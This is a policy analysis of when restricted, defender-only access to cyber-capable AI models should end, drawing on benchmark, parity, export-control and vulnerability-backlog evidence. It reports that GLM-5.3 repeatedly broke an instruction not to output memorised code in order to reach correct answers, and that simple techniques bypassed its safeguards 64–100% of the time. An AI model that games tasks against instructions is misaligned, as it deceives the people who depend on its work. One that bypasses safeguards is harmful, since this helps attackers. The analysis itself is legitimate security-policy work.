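A release date for a model would put some of the same pressure on software maintainers. Once the model is public, anyone can use it to look for flaws in any program, so each maintainer has a reason to find them first. A large company with a security team and a reputation to lose would probably respond much as it does to Project Zero.

Most maintainers are in a different position from a vendor that Project Zero has told exactly what is wrong. A maintainer facing a model's release date may not know how many flaws there are, and without vetted access cannot use the best tool for finding out. Volunteers with a long queue of bug reports already want to fix them but lack the time, and a deadline does not give them more.

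Another difference is that an early notice from Project Zero names one vendor, whereas if a model's release goes badly, most people will blame the model's developer rather than one maintainer among thousands who did nothing. Even a maintainer who fixed everything can't stop or postpone the release, and her program may depend on a library whose maintainer never looked for vulnerabilities.

Even ordinary disclosure deadlines tend to get longer when many organisations have to act together. In June 2017, Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most modern processors. Operating-system makers, browser makers and cloud companies also needed to change their products. The details became public on 3 January 2018, about seven months after the first reports.

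A fixed release date would put the most pressure on the developer. A company that knows it must open its model on 7 October has a strong reason to admit more defenders in May, pay for patches in June and work on safeguards all summer. But a company that sets its own date can also move it, as a software vendor could if it set its own disclosure deadline. The existing partners are unlikely to hold the company to the date, because they lose their privileged access when the period ends. For the date to work as Project Zero's deadline does, someone else has to be able to enforce it.

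### When each new model restarts the clock

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how a time limit that seems sensible can fail even if everyone follows it. This could happen with a six-month limit that starts when vetted partners first receive a model and restarts with each successor. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the latest version to 9 November.

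| Model | Release to vetted users | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 December 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 May 2027 |

Over the past seven months, the end of the period has been pushed back by seven months. The gaps between releases were 63, 84 and 69 days, so even a 90-day limit would have restarted each time before it expired. The limit would expire only if Anthropic stopped improving its models for a while, and competition gives it a strong reason to keep improving them.

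The obvious fix is to give each model its own time limit. Mythos Preview's cyber capability would then become public on 7 October, Mythos 5's on 9 December, and so on for the other models in the table. The public would always be six months behind the vetted users, and defenders would get the full head start with each model. But a developer might retire Mythos Preview in September, before its capability became public, because old models cost money to run. The rule would therefore have to require the company to keep the old model available or open a newer one in its place.

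Separate time limits also require deciding when a successor is different enough to get its own. Anthropic's product page calls Mythos 5 "the latest update for Mythos Preview", which suggests an improved version of the same product. If an update keeps the original time limit, the defender-only period for Mythos 5 should have ended on 7 October, along with its predecessor's. But if updates get new limits, the company can gain another six months by changing what it calls a release.

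Test scores don't settle whether a new model warrants a new clock, because a company that wants one and a critic who opposes it can cite different results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model tries to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, about 14% more than Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic gives a figure of 78.3%. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures there. But Mediasat reports that Anthropic, in a footnote, rates Mythos 5.2 as roughly on par with Opus 5.5 at finding vulnerabilities on Anthropic's other evaluations.

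A better rule would set in advance the test and the size of the improvement that a successor model needs to get its own time limit. For example, it might have to solve at least a quarter more of a named set of tasks than the last model that got its own limit. Comparing it with that model, rather than with its immediate predecessor, means that a series of small improvements can add up to the threshold. Whatever the test, the older model's time limit should keep running.

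There was no six-month limit, so nothing happened on 7 October. But the day before, Anthropic had announced that it was moving Glasswing members into its standing verification programme. A renewable limit would have required the company to justify that change to someone, rather than just post a notice.

### How a date does on the four tests

A fixed date does not track the risk, because the period ends on schedule whether defenders have fixed nearly everything or nearly nothing. In the early case of the previous section's illustration, where few attackers had the tools and most flaws were open, ending the period on a fixed date would be a serious mistake. If four in five attackers had the tools after two months, a six-month limit would keep honest users out for another four months with very little benefit. Choosing the length carefully, based on forecasts of when rivals will catch up, makes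 both errors less likely, but a fixed date cannot be adjusted if the forecasts are wrong.

The main strength of a fixed time limit is that its end is easy to verify. Anyone can tell when the date has passed and then test whether the model still refuses to build an exploit. The start is harder to check. If the clock starts at the public announcement, a developer can lengthen the period by quietly giving its partners access and announcing the model two months later. Someone who wants an early release can announce the model when only a handful of defenders are ready to use it, so that part of the period passes before most of them have begun. Starting the clock at the first outside access, and recording that date with somebody outside the company, prevents a developer from gaining time by delaying the announcement. Requiring a minimum number of active defenders before the clock starts would address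 premature announcements, but it would also give the developer a way to delay the start.

Renaming is easy because one model can have several names. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic also offers advanced cyber capabilities to vetted users on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A limit that describes the restricted capability would cover all of these models, including the ones that a limit written for "Mythos" would leave out.

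A time limit is most likely to fail through routine renewal. Whoever decides will already fear releasing too early more than too late, so an extension will usually feel like the safe choice. Some conditions make habitual renewal harder. The deciding body should have no income from the restricted model. When it grants an extension, it should publish what it expects defenders to do with the extra time, and it should report on whether they did it before granting another. Each extension could also be shorter than the last, say 60 days and then 30, with a cap on the total.

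A hard expiry guarantees that the defender-only period will eventually end, and so does a renewable limit if the rule caps the extensions. A review date does not guarantee this, nor does a limit that restarts with every new model. Because the first two are certain to end the period, they can serve as a backstop to the other triggers, even though they don't measure anything.

### Is any number of days arbitrary?

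Nobody can justify a limit of six months over five or seven, which is a common objection to fixed limits. The same is true of disclosure deadlines. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days and CERT/CC gives them 45, yet both policies have lasted for years. Vendors can work with either deadline because they know it in advance.

The exact length of a window also matters less as the window gets longer. Under Commey's formula from the previous section, with the same baseline values, the chance of success is about 17% for a one-month window, 31% for two months, 58% for six and 61% for seven. It never exceeds 71%, however long the window. Under these assumptions, debating 30 days against 60 is far more worthwhile than debating 180 against 210. Slower defenders would make the later months more valuable.

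The formula also leaves out the value of predictability. Organizations can plan around a known date much more easily than around "when it is safe". A power company can schedule a maintenance shutdown, and a hospital can include the cost of replacing old equipment in next year's budget. A software company can avoid launching its biggest product in the week when everyone gets a new tool for attacking it.

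Attackers can also see a published end date, and some will use the time before it to list systems that are slow to install patches. But attackers have less to prepare than defenders do, so the advance notice helps a hospital more than a criminal group.

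## Open-weight models reaching parity

A fixed end date does not account for what attackers can already download. Many critics of restricted access would instead end it once an open-weight model is as good at breaking into systems as the restricted one, because they see no point in the restriction after that. Their argument has five steps.

1. Attackers can get an open-weight model that is as capable as the restricted one.
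2. They can use it at similar cost and with similar skill.
3. The restriction therefore no longer denies them anything.
4. It still burdens the defenders it keeps out.
5. So it should end.

Parity means that an open-weight model matches a named restricted model on a named set of cyber tasks at a stated cost. People who disagree about whether open-weight models are "as capable" as restricted ones are often comparing different models or different tasks.

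### How far behind the open-weight models are

Testers usually express the gap in months. They give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the time between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4‑Pro and Z.ai's GLM‑5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

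In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website. A technically minded novice could do 18 of them, and only eight needed an expert. GLM‑5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4‑Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

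The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview. Each model had ten runs. GLM‑5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4‑Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work. The lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM‑5.2 better than DeepSeek V4‑Pro.

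The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of GLM‑5.2 and reached a similar result. CAISI rated the model's cyber skill close to that of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability closer to that of GPT‑5.2, a model from December 2025.

Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well below the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, GLM‑5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target on none of them, while the US models did so on 20.

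Z.ai released GLM‑5.3 in August. It is the top open-weight model on the cyber ability index run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because closed models have been improving faster. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI, which measures cyber capability by the length of task a model can handle, estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. At the older pace, a lag of eight months (the middle of AISI's range for 2025) means that closed models can handle tasks twice as long as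 open-weight models can. At the newer pace, a lag of five and a half months means tasks about 2.25 times as long, so the gap in ability could have grown slightly even though the lag shrank.

### Has any of them matched Mythos Preview?

A match four to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement would fall between 7 August and 7 November 2026. AISI did not predict one, and warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM‑5.3 on 14 August, one week into that period. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

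In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote of models as capable as Mythos Preview that "those models have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the comparison behind this conclusion. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a gap that chance alone would often produce between equally good models. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 hijacked the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of them. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several unknown flaws in a browser and chained them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

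Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to gain from alarm about a rival without safeguards. But its finding on parity is easier to believe because it weakens Anthropic's own reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

Tests of longer attacks give less support for parity. The security company Irregular ran GLM‑5.3 through 13 multistage attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT‑5.2 in December 2025, so this result fits Epoch's longer lag at least as well as it fits parity with Mythos Preview.

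On AISI's simulated network, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs in April and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 and averaged 17. Ten runs per model are too few to conclude much from the number finished. If both models had a 20% chance of finishing each run, their totals would still differ by two or more in about 39% of such comparisons. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind.

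An open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing complete browser exploits in less than five months. The evidence for parity on whole attacks is much weaker. A rule based on ExploitBench alone would probably have been triggered by October, while one based on Epoch's index would not have been triggered when Barry measured the lag.

### A fixed target and a moving one

By the time GLM‑5.3 appeared, Anthropic's vetted users had moved to Mythos 5. Z.ai compared the two models itself, and nobody had independently verified its results when CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported them. Z.ai found that GLM‑5.3 was slightly ahead on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws and confirming they are real, but well behind at turning flaws into attacks.

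| Test | Tester | Open-weight model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | GLM‑5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Simulated network, average steps | AISI, with CAISI for Kimi K3 | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 | Mythos Preview (April): 22 of 32 |
| CyberGym | Z.ai | GLM‑5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.ai | GLM‑5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
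| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | GLM‑5.3: 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

If open-weight models stay six months behind, they will match any given closed model about six months after its release but never the newest one. They would match Mythos 5, released in June, in December 2026, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in May 2027, by which time Anthropic will presumably have something better. A rule that requires parity with the developer's best model would therefore not be satisfied for as long as the developer keeps its lead. Open-weight models will probably reach parity with a fixed model, but that can only justify releasing capability at that model's level. Under a rule based on a fixed model, Anthropic would open Mythos Preview's cyber functions to everyone and keep vetting the users of Mythos 5.2.

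The name "Mythos Preview" covers more than one version. Anthropic gave its partners an improved version, which finished AISI's simulated network in 6 of 10 runs instead of 3. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. If the rule tracks whichever version the partners currently have, the developer can postpone parity by updating it, so the rule should name one version and require that its scores be kept on record.

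### Cost and skill

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of GLM‑5.2 at roughly half that of its US rivals. AISI calculated from list prices that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM‑5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 a task and GLM cost $6.12.

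Those savings apply to tasks that both models complete reliably. An attacker cares about the cost per completed attack, which includes the cost of failed runs. For example, a hypothetical model that costs $46 a run and succeeds in one run out of ten costs $460 per completed attack, while one that costs $85 a run and succeeds in three out of ten costs about $283.

GLM‑5.3 also made some exploits cheap to produce. Kumari reports that a smaller version, GLM‑5.3‑Flash, combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40, using eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM‑5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. In both cases someone else had already found the flaws, so these prices are weak evidence of what it would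 cost to discover new ones.

Safeguards on open-weight models barely hinder an attacker. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM‑5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anyone who downloads the weights can also alter the model to refuse less, and Anthropic's researchers did this while preserving most of the model's ordinary ability.

Skill is harder to compare because experts ran these tests. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, says the biggest differences in his company's tests came from the "harness", the software around a model that selects the code and directs the model to the places worth attacking. He praised GLM‑5.2 for detecting one common type of flaw but thought it was nowhere near Mythos at building exploits. A criminal group with a good harness and a slightly weaker model may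 do more damage than a novice with the best model.

An exploit is also only part of an attack. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that someone using a Firefox exploit still has to set up a malicious website and get victims to visit it. Experienced criminals already know how to do this, so "similar cost and skill" is more plausible for them than for beginners. Harnesses will also spread, which will narrow the difference.

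### What the restriction still denies, and to whom

Restricting Mythos Preview now denies little to an attacker who can run GLM‑5.3 well, but restricting Mythos 5 still denies them a good deal. In Z.ai's own timed test, Mythos 5 completed more tasks in two hours (181) than GLM‑5.3 did in six. That speed matters to an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before the target installs the patch. Parity raises s, the share of attackers with comparable tools in the waiting model, but s does not reach 1 on the day the weights become available to download.

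Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did, which weakens the claim that the restriction still burdens them. If open-weight models reach exact parity and a defender can use them as easily as an attacker can, the defender loses nothing from the restriction, and ending it would make no difference to either of them.

Many defenders can't use an open-weight model as easily as attackers can. A hospital may lack the servers or staff to run a large model, and a government agency may forbid Chinese software. Irregular explicitly instructed GLM‑5.3 not to output code memorised from training, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises organisations to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it wider access. Criminals can ignore all of this, so an open-weight match helps attackers more than it helps careful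 defenders. That is a better reason to end the restriction than the claim that the restriction has become useless.

### Saxe's case for not waiting

Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restricting access to models does harm well before open-weight models reach parity. He thought that before GLM-5.2, attackers who wanted an AI agent to work through a long task had faced serious obstacles. Now they could run one without being observed, and he expected a black market to emerge for access to such models, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. Meanwhile, the government and the developers were keeping Mythos from most of the people who had to respond.

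Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful than closed ones by removing the safety training and adding training for attack. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models anyway, because the developer's staff would watch and block them. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. He concludes that developers should make their best cyber models widely available, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He also wants US companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he considers it more dangerous for Western servers to depend on models under Chinese control.

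Saxe's argument requires only that open-weight models be good enough for serious attacks, not that they match the restricted ones. GLM‑5.3 has strengthened his case since he wrote, especially against the objection that open-weight models lag behind. Dennison's remark that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits was reasonable about GLM‑5.2, but Anthropic's ExploitBench result made it out of date within months. The objection based on cost was always weak.

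The replies about skill and speed are more convincing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos, a critic of open release, thinks its benefit to defence is exaggerated. A hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The large numbers of defenders Saxe points to help only if they can act on what the model finds.

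Saxe also observes that attackers have so far used AI mostly to improve existing methods, and that the crisis supporters of restriction expected has not happened. This is hard to reconcile with his talk of an emergency in June. If attackers adopt new tools slowly, then open-weight models have not yet done much damage, and another few months of restriction would do less harm than he supposes.

Lambert took a similar view in early October. He thought GLM‑5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures" and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Epoch's index does not support the first claim. Later that month, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it. The wave doesn't settle whether he was right, since disclosures rise when defenders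 find more flaws as well as when attackers do.

The disagreement with Saxe depends mainly on monitoring. If a developer can catch attackers who use its hosted model, it could release the model before any open-weight model matches it, and waiting for parity would only delay the release. If it can't, the release would stop adding much to what attackers have only once open-weight models reach parity.

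### When a closed rival catches up

Closed rivals caught up much sooner. In April, the month Mythos Preview was announced, AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. It was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated network attacks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. By June, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By late July, four publicly available closed models had completed AISI's simulated network, although the testers had switched off the public versions' outer safeguards.

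That was quicker than Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months might suggest. One rival already had a Mythos-class model when Anthropic made the forecast, and GLM‑5.3 followed about ten weeks later. The forecast concerned many developers, so it could still prove right, but for a trigger to end the defender-only period, the first unguarded model matters more than later ones.

A closed model that matches Anthropic's should not end the period by itself, since OpenAI also vets users of its advanced cyber functions, and Google does the same with Argon. The match was still a useful warning, because if a second company could reach the same level within weeks, Anthropic's lead did not depend on a secret that would take others years to discover.

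### Foreign availability in export control

US export law has dealt with a similar problem since the Cold War, when American companies complained that they could not sell goods to the Soviet bloc that foreign competitors already supplied. The Export Administration Act of 1979 recognised this problem as "foreign availability". Under the export regulations, foreign availability exists when a non-US source can supply the item and three conditions hold.

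- The item is available in fact, meaning that the target country makes it or can obtain it from another country.
- It is of comparable quality. Officials compare its function, its performance and any other attribute relevant to the reason for the control.
- It is available in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective.

The test fits AI models quite well. GLM‑5.3 would have counted as available in fact once people could download the weights, not on 14 August, when Z.ai announced it. Comparable quality depends on the purpose of the control. Since the developers fear exploits most, this would favour testing a model's ability to build exploits over its ability to spot flaws. Quantity is harder to apply because copying a model is free, but the computers to run it cost money. A gang that can run only one copy is in a different position from a state that can run a thousand.

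In July 1989 the Commerce Department used a finding of foreign availability to lift controls on a class of desktop computers, over the Pentagon's objections. The president could override a finding on national security grounds, but then had to negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply. The law limited those negotiations to six months, extendable to at most 18. The government could therefore keep a control after parity, but only for a limited time and with a plan for making the control effective again.

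An exporter could also submit evidence of foreign availability and get an official decision. If a small security firm thinks GLM‑5.3 has made the limits on Mythos Preview pointless, it can petition only Anthropic.

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied the same idea to AI. It controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. As open-weight models improved, the exemption would have covered more closed models without anyone having to apply. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so regulators never had to compare closed and open-weight models under it.

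The rule governed the export of weights, not access to hosted models, and its measure is poorly suited to cyber skill. CNA reports that GLM‑5.3 has the same base model as GLM‑5.2, with further training on longer and more varied tasks. GLM‑5.2 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, and the further training was enough to bring GLM‑5.3 near parity with Mythos Preview. A rule for a defender-only period would have to compare models directly on cyber tasks.

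### How people could bend a parity test

Parity is a good measure of risk only if the tasks are hard enough to separate the models. On the easier of AISI's short tasks, Mythos Preview scored in the same top group as Opus 4.6, and GLM‑5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. On a test built from the easier tasks, GLM‑5.2 would therefore have appeared to match Mythos Preview in June, when GLM‑5.2 could not complete a single exploit on ExploitBench.

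The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an even easier task from April. The security company AISLE gave eight small models, several of them open-weight, the pieces of code in which Mythos had found flaws. All eight caught a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and the smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). But AISLE had told them where to look, while Mythos had the whole operating system to search. People who want the restriction to end will prefer tasks like these, and a developer that wants to keep it can insist on testing models with the hardest attacks it knows.

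Anyone with enough computing power can download and test the open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test the restricted model. Without it, they have to trust the developer's published scores. Those scores should come from the fixed version named in the rule, and both models should be tested with the same tools and computing budget.

Weak testing of an open-weight model can hide that it has reached parity. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro slightly because it did not look for the settings and tools that would get the most out of them, whereas an attacker would. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, points out that the firms hosting open-weight models may also run them badly. For general ability, however, the same post found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost half compared with private ones.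 A fair test would give independent specialists some weeks and a budget to improve the open-weight model's results before anyone concludes that it falls short.

Developers of open-weight models have reason to overstate their achievements. In June, the Chinese company 360 claimed, without independent verification, that its Tulongfeng system had reached Mythos-equivalent capability. Accurately reported scores can also mislead. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM‑5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model was helped by remembering the original code from training, which let it notice what had changed. Irregular found the same behaviour in closed models, so a comparison on public code might overstate the capabilities of both open and closed models, by different amounts. Testing on private code would reduce this problem.

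A rival could also release its weights to end a competitor's restriction. Z.ai presented GLM‑5.3 as a challenge to restricted access, though it may have wanted publicity more than a change in Anthropic's policy. Under a parity rule, every such release would also force a competitor to widen access to a product it sells only to selected customers. The rule would then reward a company for spreading the danger. This differs from gaming as the term is used elsewhere in this report, because the release really does spread the danger. Tying the trigger to a fixed older model limits the reward, since the competitor's newest product stays restricted.

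The parity rule should count the models attackers can obtain, legally or not. If it counted only models that Americans may lawfully download, a ban on open weights would keep the rule's condition from being met even while foreign criminals went on using GLM‑5.3. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far, but Congress could ban their release, and a developer with a restricted product would have a commercial reason to support the ban.

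A ban that actually stopped new open-weight releases, such as one by China on its own companies, would make attackers wait longer for comparable tools, so the defender-only restriction would remain useful. Closed developers' safeguards would have the same effect if they slowed the copying of their models. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's public models, which block advanced cyber requests, and so missed the skills that those blocks protect. In such cases, the parity criterion could go unmet for years and the restriction would be justified in that time, but defenders with neither vetted access nor a comparable open-weight model would have to go without the capability.

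## Clearing the backlog of critical vulnerabilities

A backlog trigger depends on how much attackers could break into with their tools, whereas parity depends on which tools they can get. Anthropic started Glasswing so that defenders could fix the worst flaws first, so the obvious time to release the model is when those flaws have been fixed. The rule is easy to explain and gives software makers a target. But applying it requires counting the flaws, and people use the word "backlog" for several different counts, some many times larger than others.

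### What people count as the backlog

A model that scans a program produces candidate reports of flaws, which are unconfirmed until somebody reproduces the problem. A confirmed flaw stays in the software until the maintainers accept a patch, and it stays on each running system until the owner installs the new version. An attacker may therefore still be able to use a flaw to break into a hospital's systems six months after the maintainers fixed it.

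In the strict sense, a confirmed flaw stays in the known backlog until the systems that run the software have the fix. No count includes latent flaws, which are flaws in deployed software that no defender has found.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The dashboard covers only the early stages.

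| Quantity | Anthropic's open-source scans, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate reports | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reported flaws without a released patch | 4,458 |
| Flaws still present on running systems | Unknown |
| Latent flaws | Unknown |

The third figure is the number of reports that maintainers had received (5,087) minus the number they had patched (629). It includes some false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check.

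### Glasswing's figures

The best-known Glasswing figure, more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found by June, is the hardest to examine. Partners found most of these flaws by searching their own software. In its May update, Anthropic gave a few examples, such as 400 serious flaws at the internet company Cloudflare, but not the total number that partners had fixed.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects are better documented. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were real flaws of high or critical severity. If that share holds for the rest, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

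The unreviewed findings may well be less reliable. The software supply-chain company Echo studied the 1,900 findings of all severities that outside firms had reviewed by then. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo thinks these were unlikely to be a random sample, so the high success rate may only describe the best candidates. Anthropic later began sending maintainers unreviewed findings through a free scanning service. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine were still awaiting assessment. Results from one heavily studied project are weak evidence about the other 679 on the dashboard, but they are a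 reason not to count unreviewed candidates as confirmed flaws.

Maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Anthropic noted that the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

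*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported across all severities had been patched by that day, or 6%. By November the patched share had doubled to 12%, but the number of unpatched vulnerabilities had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. These figures can be used to argue for ending the restriction or for keeping it, depending on whether one cites the patched share or the number still unpatched.

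Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. He found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard lists 629. The dashboard may include fixes that the ledger does not yet show. Garrity compares the 15 new fixes with 11,813 new findings. That comparison is unfair because most of those findings are unreviewed candidates, and maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them. Comparing fixes with reports is fairer, but the result is still poor.

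### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI used its newest cyber model to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT‑6 Cyber. OpenAI was looking for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine become "root", the user who controls everything. Such a flaw doesn't let an attacker break in from the internet, but it makes a small break-in much worse.

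Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes how the search worked.

1. One group of AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. This left about 7% of more than 40 million lines of code.
2. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each one on isolated virtual machines. It reproduced 1,724, or about 75%.
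4. Other agents attacked machines that had a normal Linux distribution's protections switched on. They built 1,169 working root exploits.
5. OpenAI grouped the exploits that relied on the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws.

The system also drafted a patch for each flaw. Security researchers check every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sends anything to the kernel's maintainers. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 root exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

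The scan and the human analysis took ten days. By then, 61 of the 948 flaws had patches in the main version of Linux, 43 had patches in preparation, and people were already reporting or discussing 299 in public. If those groups don't overlap, 545 flaws were in none of them. Much of the progress on the other 403 was not OpenAI's work. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that the maintainers had moved ahead on their own during the analysis, and that OpenAI's patches are proposals for them to evaluate.

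### A stronger model finds a bigger backlog

OpenAI had run a similar search in July with GPT‑5.6 Sol, which found 166 root flaws. After developers had spent three months hardening the kernel, the new model found almost six times as many. Most of these flaws had probably been there in July, but the older model missed them.

Besides using a different model, OpenAI searched more extensively in October. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives the July run's cost as $513,690, against about $1.21 million in October. If the number of flaws found rose in proportion to spending, the extra money would explain an increase to about 390. The rest of the increase would come from the model and changes in the method.

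Successive AI models have also kept finding vulnerabilities in Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed another 271. In November OpenAI announced that GPT‑6 Cyber had found 81 high-severity flaws, which Mozilla has also fixed. Some of those 81 may be in new code. But after each round of fixes, Mozilla could have truthfully announced that no known vulnerabilities remained, and a stronger model would then have found more.

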